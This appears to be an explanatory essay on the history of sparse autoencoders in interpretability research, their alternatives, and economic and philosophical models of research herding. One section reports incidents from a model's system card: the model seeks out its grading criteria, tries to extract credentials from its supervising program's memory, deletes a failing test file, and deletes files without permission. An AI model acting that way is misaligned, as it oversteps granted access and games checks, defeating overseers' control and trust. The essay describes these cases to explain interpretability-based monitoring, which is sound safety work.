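Marks saw less reason to abandon SAEs because he had never hoped for a complete inventory of a model's concepts. He thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already. He had described this as a central idea of his research in April 2024, well before the negative results. He saw an SAE as a fancy way of clustering activations, loosely connected to what the model does. He accepted that people who had hoped for enumerative safety, the plan to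 check a full list of features for dangerous ones, probably needed to change their minds.

Marks attributed only about 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value to discovering problems nobody had anticipated, which Nanda and his colleagues saw as the main use of SAEs. He was more interested in cases where people know what is wrong but have no data that isolates it. Suppose a company trains a classifier to recognise professions from short biographies, and in its data every nurse is a woman and every professor a man. The classifier may learn to detect gender instead, and no example in the data separates gender from profession. With a method called SHIFT, Marks and his coauthors inspected the latents that the classifier relied on and switched off those that seemed to be about gender, without needing new labels.

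Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks admitted that the task had been easier than he thought, and that he was now less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones. He still believed that interpretability could solve problems of this kind when almost nothing else could. A reader doubted that such problems would come up much in practice, since anyone who could afford the interpretability research could also afford to collect better data. That objection is fair for biographies but weaker for another of Marks's examples, telling whether a model gives the answer it believes or the answer it thinks people want to hear. Data that separates the two is hard to collect when people don't know the right answer themselves.

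OpenAI researchers also kept using SAEs. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, published on the same day as DeepMind's pragmatic vision, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used SAEs to investigate why a model gives misaligned answers.

More surprisingly, DeepMind released a much larger collection of SAEs less than three weeks later, on 19 December. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), making it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first Gemma Scope, and training more than a trillion parameters. The collection covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes transcoders for every layer, and cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest models.

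The release was consistent with what the team had said in March. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeated that the team had deprioritised fundamental research on such tools but hoped others would find them useful. The team also applied its earlier findings by using a version of Matryoshka training to reduce absorption, and by fine-tuning SAEs on real chatbot responses, as it had done in the harmful-request study.

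In a technical paper dated September 2025, McDougall and colleagues presented the collection as a response to "a surge of recent work using SAEs". Research that used SAEs was apparently growing six months after DeepMind stepped back from research on SAEs themselves, which makes it harder to argue that everyone had abandoned them. Conmy and Nanda, who had been among the most open about their disappointment, were co-authors. Newcomers would also continue to meet SAEs early, because the ARENA course planned to switch its exercises to the new collection.

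### Did people leave because others did?

Potts thinks the retreat was as irrational as the boom. He recalled in 2026 that most negative evaluations of SAEs had carried little weight until influential insiders began to criticise SAEs, and that opinion then turned shockingly fast. He said people wrote off all of interpretability when the evidence showed only that one of its tools had limited uses, which he compared to deciding that carpentry is useless after learning that jigsaws are good only for curves. Garriga-Alonso also described an overcorrection, in which people told him that SAEs didn't work, implying that he should do something else. He too dates the turning point to DeepMind's announcement.

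Both men have a stake. Potts coauthored one of the outside evaluations that he thinks people ignored, and Garriga-Alonso has worked on tools for testing SAEs. But Garriga-Alonso was not simply defending an old enthusiasm, since he had not followed the excitement of 2024 and admits that SAEs did not help his own research at all.

The contents of the DeepMind post partly support the view that researchers were deferring to DeepMind. Kantamneni and colleagues had published a much broader test of SAE probes a month earlier. If researchers had responded only to new experimental evidence, that paper should have influenced them at least as much. But the post also offered a useful assessment of all the recent results by people who had spent a year on SAEs and had reason to want them to succeed. A researcher without time to read every paper could reasonably give that assessment a lot of weight, though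 this would still be deference.

Opinion in a field can change suddenly without researchers copying one another. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking the odds are 4 to 1 that SAEs will transform the field, and that a failed test is twice as likely if they won't. Each failure then halves the odds. The researcher would look like a supporter after the first failure, at 2 to 1, and a sceptic after the third, at 1 to 2. A fourth would bring the odds to 1 to 4. At least four groups reported failures on practical tasks between October 2024 and March 2025, so many people who read the same papers could have changed sides within weeks of one another. These studies were not fully independent, so their failures should count for somewhat less than in this calculation.

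The order of events is also evidence against copying among the leading groups. Nanda was publicly reviewing the biggest problems with SAEs in December 2024. Another researcher, commenting on DeepMind's pragmatic vision, recalled explaining a move away from mechanistic interpretability almost a year earlier. Anthropic and Sharkey's group had already started on their alternatives by the time of the March announcement. Anthropic also moved to transcoders, Sharkey to weights and DeepMind to a mixture of other topics, whereas groups that copy one another should end up working on the same thing.

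DeepMind also acknowledged its outside critics. In March it cited the steering results of Potts's group among its reasons, and in December it thanked Potts, Stephen Casper, Marks and others for making many of its points first. Those arguments had therefore been available for some time, in Casper's case since at least May 2024.

The evidence for imitation is stronger among people further from the research. DeepMind concluded that SAEs were a useful tool that had received too much attention, and someone persuaded by its evidence should have concluded the same. The people Garriga-Alonso met had drawn a much cruder conclusion, and Potts says that the December post made many people he knew more sceptical of interpretability as a whole. If people were following a famous team, one would expect a simplified verdict to spread faster than the reasons for it. But this evidence consists of two researchers'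 recollections of conversations. Nobody seems to have counted how many people stopped working on SAEs in 2025, or asked them why.

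## What sparse autoencoders have been used for since mid-2025

Published research on SAEs does not appear to have shrunk after DeepMind's announcement. Lamsiyah and colleagues surveyed 138 studies, with coverage up to 12 October 2026, and sorted them by main topic and year.

| Main topic | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE design | 1 | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Methods for describing and testing latents | 0 | 4 | 13 | 16 |
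| Circuits and reasoning | 0 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Safety and alignment | 0 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Knowledge and retrieval | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Linguistic structure | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Text analysis | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Speech and images | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Total | 1 | 18 | 53 | 66 |

These numbers come from a sample, and nobody seems to have published a full census. Lamsiyah and colleagues searched mainly for work from 2024 onwards, kept 138 of 194 candidates and warn against reading the table as a growth curve. They also date each study by the version they cite, so the September 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues counts as 2024, when a conference published it. Some of the 2026 studies must likewise be work from 2025. But the survey also cites at least five preprints from August and September 2026, which cannot be older papers counted late. The growth may be exaggerated, but a collapse in the number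 of studies after March 2025 would probably still show in the table.

The mix of topics did change between 2025 and 2026. The share of studies on SAE design fell from 23 to 15 per cent, the direction DeepMind had recommended, and the number of studies on speech and images rose from one to eleven.

In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Garriga-Alonso claims that people kept telling him SAEs didn't work. This doesn't necessarily contradict the survey, because he was describing conversations among interpretability researchers, many of whom publish on forums that the survey did not search. Enthusiasm could have collapsed among them while language-processing researchers elsewhere were still taking up the method. Some work on SAEs themselves continued even at the leading laboratories. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presented a new variant,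 the turn-averaged SAE, from the company's fellowship programme.

### Known and unknown concepts

One defence of this continuing work is that researchers had tested SAEs on the wrong tasks. In *Position*, which the machine-learning conference ICML published in 2026, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs are weak when the researcher already knows which concept matters, as in detecting basketball players or making a model flatter users less. They argue that SAEs are strong when the researcher is still looking for the concept, as in finding out why certain headlines get more clicks, because an SAE supplies a list of candidates to search through. Everyone knows what surprise is, for example, but a researcher may not have known that it predicts clicks.

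Their main example is a method for generating hypotheses, which Movva developed with others:

1. Train an SAE on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent a whole text, such as a headline.
2. Pick the latents that best predict the outcome, such as the number of clicks.
3. Have a language model describe what each of these latents responds to. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for instance that surprising headlines get more clicks.

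The procedure with an SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the same procedure without one, and more than asking a language model directly. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful. Most of the early evidence for SAEs did not include comparisons with baselines.

Peng and colleagues also explain why a poor latent can still be useful for discovery. Suppose a latent for surprise is active on only 60 of 100 surprising headlines. It would miss 40 of them if used as a detector, but it can still lead a researcher to a hypothesis about surprise. The researcher can then have a language model label every headline and test the hypothesis without using the latent again.

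The argument's weakness is that Peng and colleagues distinguished between known and unknown concepts after seeing the results. They discuss two large negative evaluations and two main positive cases, and one of the positive cases used transcoders, which they count as a kind of SAE. In that case, Anthropic asked Claude for a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and a latent for "rabbit" was active before Claude began the second line, so Claude had apparently planned the rhyme. Peng and colleagues accept that positive results for known concepts are also increasing, and that a reader who thinks the most important problems involve known concepts has little reason to devote more effort to SAEs.

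DeepMind's researchers had reached a similar view by December 2025. That month, Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, who had both worked on the March announcement, coauthored a toolkit that uses SAEs to analyse text data.

### Faults in datasets

Datasets are a fair test of the idea, since people rarely know in advance what is wrong with them. Companies train chatbots on preference data, which records which of two answers people thought was better. Peng and colleagues cite a study in which Movva and others looked for latents that predicted these choices. Toxic answers often won, and answers that stressed environmental sustainability often lost, so a company that trained on this data could make its chatbot worse without noticing. Tjuatja and Neubig used SAEs to compare two sizes of the same model and found that the larger one was better at reproducing archaic spellings, such as "wood" for "would",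 a difference few people would have thought to test for.

These are the sort of discoveries Peng and colleagues have in mind, but they may also have been possible without an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to find faults in datasets, and they were able to find the same faults with a linear probe, though it took more work. An SAE may save a lot of effort here without revealing anything that simpler methods would miss.

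### Claude Mythos Preview

The most prominent recent use of SAEs doesn't fit neatly into either category. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report on what was then its most advanced model, Anthropic describes training an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and using it both to monitor training and to investigate particular incidents.

The monitoring started with a list of known concepts, such as deception and distress. An automated pipeline found latents matching each concept by using pairs of examples, one with the concept and one without. The team then sampled transcripts from training and flagged those where a latent's highest activation was in the top 1 per cent of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and people read the most worrying ones. In one transcript, a latent for "strategic manipulation" was active while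 the model searched the computer's files for its grading criteria.

According to Peng and colleagues' division, a probe should do this job better. Anthropic could have trained one on the same pairs of examples, but it reports no comparison. However, the incidents were not known in advance, even though the concepts were, and a rough detector may be good enough to find them if people check what it flags.

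The investigation concerned overly aggressive actions. In one case, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. When the user insisted that it had done this before, the model searched for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. Latents for security risks, risky code and persisting after failure were active during the incident. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model represented its actions as unsafe, though not clearly as wrong.

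According to the system card, when the researchers suppressed the latent for "unsafe and risky code", the model searched for credentials less. It no longer considered reading the program's memory and continued by ordinary means. Amplifying the latent also reduced the searching, but because the model often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. These results don't support Astral Codex Ten's account, in which Anthropic blocked the latents for security risks and unsafe code and the model became even more aggressive because it could no longer think "this is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it".

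In some other settings, moderately increasing such a latent made the bad behaviour more common, while increasing it further led to refusals. Anthropic suggests that these latents represent both the idea of a forbidden action and the sense that it is wrong. This is plausible, but the detailed results come from one transcript and an early version of the model. They still show that a latent's label is a poor guide to the effect of increasing or decreasing it.

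Another method was more useful than SAEs in one part of the investigation, where the team looked for directions that changed how often the model took destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. The directions that had a reliable effect represented emotions or personality traits, and researchers had made them by contrasting sets of examples, without an SAE. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, apparently because the model deliberated less.

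The strongest evidence against Peng and colleagues' argument is a case in which an SAE missed something nobody had specified in advance. The model deleted a test file after its own change had made the test fail, and its written reasoning never mentioned being graded. An activation verbaliser, a language model trained to describe activations in words, mentioned a grader on about 10 per cent of the tokens. An SAE latent for knowingly breaking rules became active, but the team found no latent for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusted the verbaliser and suspected that its SAE was too small to have learnt the concept. SAEs may be better than probes at finding the unexpected, but activation verbalisers can now be used for this too.

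### Random baselines and noisy benchmarks

Meanwhile, the negative evidence has shifted from what SAEs can do to whether researchers can tell a good SAE from a bad one. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data and also trained them on real language models while keeping part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. In one version they froze the decoder's directions, and in another they froze the encoder. In a third, the decoder's directions could move only a limited distance from their starting points.

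The restricted SAEs did almost as well as normal ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how accurately written descriptions fit the latents, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits to what the model says. The gap was somewhat larger for reconstruction (0.79 against 0.85).

The rest of each SAE was still trained, so this doesn't mean that random numbers are as good as a trained SAE. The third version also isn't fully random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means pointing the same way. At that limit, a direction of length one has a part of length 0.6 at right angles to its starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can change where that part points, which leaves a good deal of room to learn. The researchers conclude only that a high score on these tests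 does not show that an SAE has found meaningful features, and this narrower claim holds up well.

SAEs also had one clear success on the artificial data. When every feature was equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9 per cent of the true directions, while BatchTopK closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. But the researchers had set k, the number of active latents, to the true average of 20, and nobody knows the right value for a real language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another artificial experiment in which TopK recovered 98.4 per cent of the directions when k was 20 but only 23.4 per cent when k was 50.

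Three months later, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, which Chanin had helped create. Two of the benchmark's measures failed badly. One, spurious correlation removal, adapts Marks's SHIFT method to test whether deleting latents removes a classifier's bias. The other deletes the latents that matter most for recognising one category, such as a profession, and checks that the classifiers for other categories still work. On some settings, both scores fell during training, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one.

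The remaining measures were noisier than researchers had assumed. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each, from different random starting points. On only seven of 34 scores were the differences between variants clearly larger than chance would produce, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best in each of the three rounds. Since papers on SAE design often rest on similarly small differences, some of the improvements they reported were probably luck. The most reliable measure of usefulness came from the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues had compiled to show that SAEs were not useful for probing.

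Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the latents that contribute most to an SAE's activity were the hardest to interpret and the most likely to duplicate one another. The ten most frequently active latents supply about 8 per cent of the total activity on an input in a typical SAE, and more than 30 per cent in some. Averaging over all latents hides this problem, as Smith and colleagues had warned in March 2025.

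SAEs have also kept losing comparisons on known concepts, as they did in AxBench. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a 2026 benchmark in which Gurgurov and others steered Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language. Directions taken from the difference between average activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while directions computed the same way from SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, 20 and 25, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap.

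Some positive results also look weaker when examined closely. One method in the survey uses SAE latents to fix errors that irrelevant documents cause in a model's answers, but it works only if the correct answer is already known.

### Putting activations into words

In 2026 much of the new attention has gone to activation verbalisers. *Activation Oracles* (2025), by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, describes models that answer questions about another model's activations. The team fine-tuned them on about a million examples. This took ten hours on one graphics processor for an eight-billion-parameter model, so newcomers can use the method, as they could use SAEs in 2023.

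The natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no prepared questions and is much closer to an SAE. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced Anthropic's version on 7 May. One language model turns an activation into a passage of text, and a second turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstructed activation resemble the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) says the difference from an SAE is that ordinary English replaces the learnt dictionary, so nobody has to work out afterwards what each entry means.

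The NLA also has the SAE's main weakness, because a text can be good for reconstruction without being a good explanation. For example, it could repeat the words the model was reading. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an early version by Slava Chalnev. The texts this version produced were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

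Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that the explanations became more informative as reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that this was true only up to a point. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tested them repeatedly along the way. Every score rose over the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the NLAs got worse at revealing how the model had solved a maths problem or when a book was written. SAE researchers had likewise found that better reconstruction stopped making latents more useful.

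Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether an NLA can reveal information that a model encodes but can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English, and asked two similar questions about other texts. Qwen usually answered more accurately from the NLA's descriptions than from the texts themselves. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen by reading only the texts, so a stronger model is the more relevant baseline for someone who just wants the answer.

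Another problem is that NLAs often invent details. Bazzani and Mossing reduced this by briefly rewarding claims that another model could verify. Activation oracles can instead give answers that are too generic to check. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a safety test in which this was true of about half of their free-text answers.

### One method or several

According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers have given up hope of "One True Technique". Its guide to the field covers linear probes, SAEs, two kinds of verbaliser, emotion directions and the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change in an activation affects the chance that the model will say a particular word. The Mythos Preview team used several of these methods and trusted a finding more when two of them agreed. In 2024, by contrast, Christopher Potts kept meeting junior researchers who could not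 imagine an alternative to SAEs. However, the guide loosely follows a breakdown based on Anthropic's system card, so the variety of methods it covers may reflect one company's work more than the field's.

There are also signs that researchers are crowding into NLAs. At least four papers on them appeared in October and November 2026. Neuronpedia (2026), the website that helped newcomers browse SAE latents, now lets them try NLAs and links to code for training their own. Bazzani did his work in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Some of the people are also the same. Kantamneni is a lead author of the Anthropic paper, and Samuel Marks, who had defended SAEs, is a coauthor. The SAE boom also had a leading laboratory, free tools and a place for beginners to start. These similarities don't prove herding, since describing activations in plain English is an obvious goal.

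Criticism of NLAs has come much sooner than criticism of SAEs did. Papers questioning whether NLAs explain anything appeared five months after Anthropic's NLA paper, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues' study of SAE probes took about seventeen months to appear. Researchers also seem more willing to use demanding baselines. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and others that tested methods for predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several methods that read activations, including NLAs, did no better than a baseline given only the transcript.

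Lamsiyah and colleagues now recommend starting with a well-tuned probe to detect a known concept, and with directions taken straight from the activations to control a model. They would reserve SAEs mainly for work that needs a large, reusable list of concepts, such as open-ended discovery. Practice doesn't always follow this advice, as Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview shows. A company under pressure to find problems before a release may reasonably use whatever flags them, but without a comparison with these other methods, nobody knows whether the SAE was worth training.

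## What models of herding and divided research effort predict

Whether crowding around one method does harm depends on why researchers joined and how much each additional researcher contributes. Economists published formal models of the first question in 1992, and philosophers of science have worked on the second since at least 1990. These models weren't built for interpretability and leave out most of what research is like, but we can test a few of their predictions against the history of SAEs.

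### Copying when only choices are visible

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, imagined people deciding one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person gets one private clue and sees what everyone before them chose, but not why. Suppose clues are right 70 per cent of the time and a new research method is good.

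1. The first researcher has only her own clue, so she follows it.
2. The second can infer her clue from her choice. If his own clue agrees with it, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. If the first two both adopted the method, the third adopts it whatever her own clue, because their choices outweigh it. If both rejected it, she rejects it. If they split, their clues cancel out and she is in the same position as the first researcher.

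An information cascade begins once the third researcher ignores her clue. The fourth then learns nothing new from her choice, so he ignores his clue too, and so does everyone after him.

The first two people both adopt if the first clue is right and the second either is right or is wrong but the coin toss favours adopting. The probability of this is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.15) = 0.595. They both reject with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 0.195. In the remaining 21 per cent of cases they split and the process starts again. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is 0.21⁵, or about 0.04 per cent. About a quarter of cascades (0.195 / 0.79) are wrong.

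So a crowd of any size is right about 75 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than one person with one clue. If 11 people instead shared their clues and followed the majority, they would be right 92 per cent of the time.

In early 2025, after news that SAEs scored about as well on random networks as on trained ones, a self-described outsider asked on a forum how seriously to take it. The outsider put SAEs at half of mechanistic interpretability and thought it unlikely that so many talented people had gone astray. If a hundred people had each weighed up SAEs separately, this would be an excellent argument, since the majority of a hundred such clues is almost certain to be right. If 98 of them had copied the first two, it would be worth little more than one researcher's opinion. The size of the crowd doesn't reveal which of these happened. (One reply allowed that the field might have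 gone astray, though not for the reasons in that paper.)

### The trouble with a slightly better leader

In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, giving the first person a small, known advantage in information can also make nearly everyone else worse off. Suppose her clues are right 71 per cent of the time and everyone else's 70. The second person copies her even when his own clue disagrees, because hers is more reliable. Everyone after him does the same, and the crowd is right 71 per cent of the time. Now suppose her clues are right only 69 per cent of the time. The second person follows his own clue, so the third person can learn from his choice. Working through the same steps, the crowd ends up right about 80 per cent of the time.

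The model predicts that the reputation of a scientific theory's early supporters will matter a lot, since even physicists can't examine the evidence for every major theory. SAEs fit this reasonably well. Sharkey's team published the idea in 2022 and it attracted a few replications, but many more researchers took it up after Anthropic's paper. That paper also contained much more evidence than the 2022 report, so we can't tell whether Anthropic's reputation or its results drew them in.

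*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) developed the same idea independently, and its examples include academics who choose a topic because it is "hot". It describes 100 people choosing between two restaurants, A and B. They all start out thinking that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Ninety-nine of them have private clues that favour B, but the one whose clue favours A chooses first and picks A. The second person's clue cancels out hers, so he falls back on the general opinion and also chooses A. All 100 end up in A, although their clues taken together make it practically certain that B is better. The second person loses nothing by following the first, but the people behind him are worse off because they never learn that his clue favoured B.

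The restaurant example simplifies Banerjee's full model, in which there are countless options and only one works. If half the people have a lead and half of the leads are right, then about a third of the time nobody tries the option that works, no matter how large the population. Banerjee's remedy is to keep the first few people from seeing one another's choices. A mentorship programme could try something similar by asking applicants for a project idea before teaching them the fashionable method, whereas Neel Nanda's trainees heard the lecture on SAEs first.

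### Why one result can turn a crowd

A cascade is easy to break because it contains so little information. In the example above, two adoptions are about three times as likely if the method is good as if it is bad (0.595 against 0.195), so the third person puts the odds that the method is good at about 3 to 1. The three-thousandth person arrives at the same odds, because nobody in between has added any information.

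A negative clue of her own cuts those odds to about 1.3 to 1, which is not enough to change her mind. But if someone publishes a negative result that is also right 70 per cent of the time, everybody's odds fall to 1.3 to 1, and the next person with a negative clue of her own will reject the method. People's own evidence then affects their choices again. If the published result is instead right 90 per cent of the time, the odds fall to about 1 to 3, and even a person with a positive clue rejects the method. The whole crowd reverses at once, however large it is.

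Opinion about SAEs turned within weeks in the spring of 2025, as the model predicts, but this could also have happened if everyone had reacted independently to the same run of bad results. What triggered the change is a better clue to whether researchers were following each other. Christopher Potts recalls that criticism had little effect until influential insiders joined in, which fits the version of the model with a trusted leader, though this is one critic's memory and may be unreliable.

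The model assumes that people see only each other's choices, but researchers also publish their reasons and data. When people can see the clues behind the choices, a long enough run of unfavorable clues will always reverse the crowd's choice. Banerjee adds that herding can disappear when people can adjust their choices finely enough to show what they know, as a researcher might by spending a day a week on SAEs. The model is therefore a poor match for someone who wrote SAE papers for a year, but a good one for a trainee with two weeks to impress a supervisor.

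The DeepMind team falls somewhere in between. Its own bad results would not have been enough to make it change course, just as a private clue is not enough to change the choice of a person in a cascade. But the team published its results, which nobody in the model can do. Someone would have had to ask others in 2024 to find out how many had doubts they never acted on.

### Splitting people between two methods

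Too many people can choose the same method even without copying each other. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-rays, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give an individual the better chance, so every chemist uses them. However, only guesswork would have found the answer. Each chemist chose sensibly, but the community would have done better with a few people on the less promising method.

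This is because each extra person usually adds less than the last. In an invented example, n people working on method A succeed with probability 0.6(1 − e^(−n/20)), and n people working on method B succeed, independently, with probability 0.3(1 − e^(−n/20)). The first factor is the method's maximum chance of success with unlimited effort, and the second is the share of that maximum that n people achieve.

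With 100 people on A, the chance of success is 0.6 × 0.993, or about 0.60. Moving 30 of them to B lowers A's chance to 0.58 and gives B a chance of 0.23. The chance that at least one method succeeds is then 1 − (0.42 × 0.77), or about 0.68, which is eight percentage points higher than before, even though everyone correctly considers B the worse method.

Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass, where the first few people achieve almost nothing. The last column of the table uses his formula for this case. The ceilings are still 0.6 and 0.3, but a method is assumed to reach its ceiling only if all 100 people work on it.

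| People on A / B | Chance of success, diminishing returns | Chance of success, critical mass of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 70 / 30 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.67 | 0.41 |

Whether the field over-invested in SAEs depends partly on whether adding researchers had begun to bring diminishing returns or the field was still short of critical mass. Smith and colleagues speculated that it had over-invested, which implies that the additional researchers would have achieved more elsewhere. Some evidence points to diminishing returns, since more than a year of new SAE designs brought little or no improvement at probing. But a full list of a large model's features was still very far off, and someone who took that goal seriously could reply that the field had never come near critical mass.

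Kitcher's own calculation assumes that the two methods can't both succeed. Hedging then looks even better, because the 70/30 split would give 0.81. The more worrying possibility for SAEs is that B can work only where A would have worked too, in which case no split can do better than 0.60. Transcoders rest on the same assumption about sparse latents as SAEs. If it is false, researchers who moved from SAEs to transcoders did little to diversify the field's research. Sharkey's work on weights is a better hedge by this standard.

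### Can ambition do the spreading?

Kitcher suggests that selfish scientists may divide their effort between methods better than high-minded ones. Suppose that whenever a method succeeds, a randomly chosen person working on it wins a prize. With all 100 people on A, each has a 0.6 per cent chance of winning. The first to move to B would have a 1.5 per cent chance, so she moves and others follow. Because each additional person on a method adds less to its chance of success, the movement stops at 72 on A and 28 on B, where nobody gains by switching. The community's chance of success is then 68 per cent, about as high as it can be.

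Ambition is less effective at spreading researchers across methods when a method needs a critical mass. Suppose 40 people are enough to give either method its best chance of success. A split of 60 and 40 would then be ideal, but someone who switched from A to B on their own would have almost no chance of a prize. If a laboratory head took 20 people to B, each would have a chance of 0.75 per cent instead of 0.6. Kitcher concludes that some autocracy in laboratories can make a field more flexible.

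Sharkey's team and the teams at Anthropic and DeepMind did change direction as groups. Kitcher also imagines a philosopher-monarch who assigns scientists to problems for the common good. MATS came closest to that role when it cut the share of its places that went to interpretability, before most of the bad news about SAEs came out.

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens applies the same reasoning to the custom of giving nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He argues that this custom directs researchers efficiently when a second success adds little to the first, as he thinks is typical of science, even though it looks unfair to a runner-up who was a week behind. A researcher who joins a crowded race will probably lose, so she has a reason to look for a less crowded one.

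Banerjee is less optimistic. In his model, a larger reward for the first person to pick the right option makes people follow their own clues for longer. But once enough others have chosen the same option, their number is such convincing evidence that even a well-informed person gives up on the larger reward and joins them. People with no clue of their own follow others from the start.

SAE research wasn't much of a winner-takes-all race. Cunningham and colleagues published a few weeks before Anthropic, and both papers became standard references. A second SAE is also useful if it covers a different model, so a newcomer to a crowded topic could still expect some credit. Strevens's argument would therefore predict only weak pressure on researchers to spread out across topics.

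A more serious problem is that Kitcher assumes everyone can recognise a right answer. There was no ground truth to check SAEs against, and in 2024 a better reconstruction score could be enough for a publication. In terms of the prize model, researchers working on A were rewarded every few months although A had not succeeded. Ambitious researchers therefore had no reason to leave, and the self-interest that Kitcher expects to spread them across methods would have concentrated them on A.

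Credit for being first may also affect who checks the results. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that Kitcher's and Strevens's favourable view of this incentive takes the reliability of findings for granted, and that rewarding priority systematically discourages replication. Comparing a linear probe with somebody else's SAE is not quite replication, but researchers who do it run a similar risk of spending months confirming what people already believe. That would help explain why the comparisons came late. It doesn't explain why at least four groups then published them within six months. By that time SAEs were so popular that a negative result about them was news, so critics could also earn credit for being first.

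### When good communication ends the search

In papers from 2007 and 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman modeled researchers who share all their data and reason correctly from it. They can still settle on the worse option, because they all see the same results at once, and those results can be misleading by chance.

His main example is stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in the stomach, probably because the doctor had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Most researchers dropped the correct idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and few investigated it seriously again until the late 1970s.

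*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with two drugs. Doctors know that the old one works half the time. The new one works 50.1 per cent of the time, but they don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug she thinks is better, then updates her belief using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with. If every doctor comes to prefer the old drug, nobody collects any more data on the new one, so the mistake is permanent.

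With 1,000 patients, the new drug should cure 501 on average, but chance typically moves the number by about 16, so nearly half of all such batches will make the better drug look worse. If every doctor sees every batch, a short run of bad results can convince them all that the new drug is worse. If each doctor hears only from two neighbours in a ring, somebody will probably keep prescribing the new drug long enough to collect the data that shows it is better. Zollman found that rings were slower to agree than fully connected groups but more often right. Stubborn opinions can protect a group in the same way.

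When Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with other parameter values, the advantage of rings mostly disappeared. It remained only when there were few researchers, small batches of data and two nearly equal options. If the new drug worked 60 per cent of the time, a batch of 1,000 patients would almost never mislead anyone, and keeping doctors apart would only delay the right decision. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, likewise warn that keeping opinions diverse can do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works.

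Both conditions occur in the SAE case, but for different questions. On some practical tasks, such as steering, a simple prompt beat SAEs by a wide margin, so researchers who heard about this result quickly were probably just better informed. Whether a much improved SAE could list all of a model's concepts is a harder question. Few people were working on it, most of them read the same few forums, and the evidence was noisy. Zollman's model gives some reason to worry about how quickly people gave up on the idea.

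It also points to a danger that most criticism of the boom leaves out, which is dropping a new option too early. In the two-drug version, adopting the new drug too eagerly is a mistake that corrects itself because using the drug produces data, whereas dropping it too early can last because the data stop. If the field had dropped SAEs too early in this sense, new evidence about them should have stopped appearing after March 2025, but researchers were still training and testing them in 2026. During the boom, the options at risk were the ones that SAEs had crowded out. There is less evidence about those, and nobody knows what a larger group working on weights in 2024 would have found.

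### The case for working on the same thing

All of these models except Kitcher's critical-mass case assume that researchers get no direct benefit from others working on the same method. In practice, they share code, data and reviewers, and can build on each other's recent work. A website like Neuronpedia is worth building for a thousand users but not for ten.

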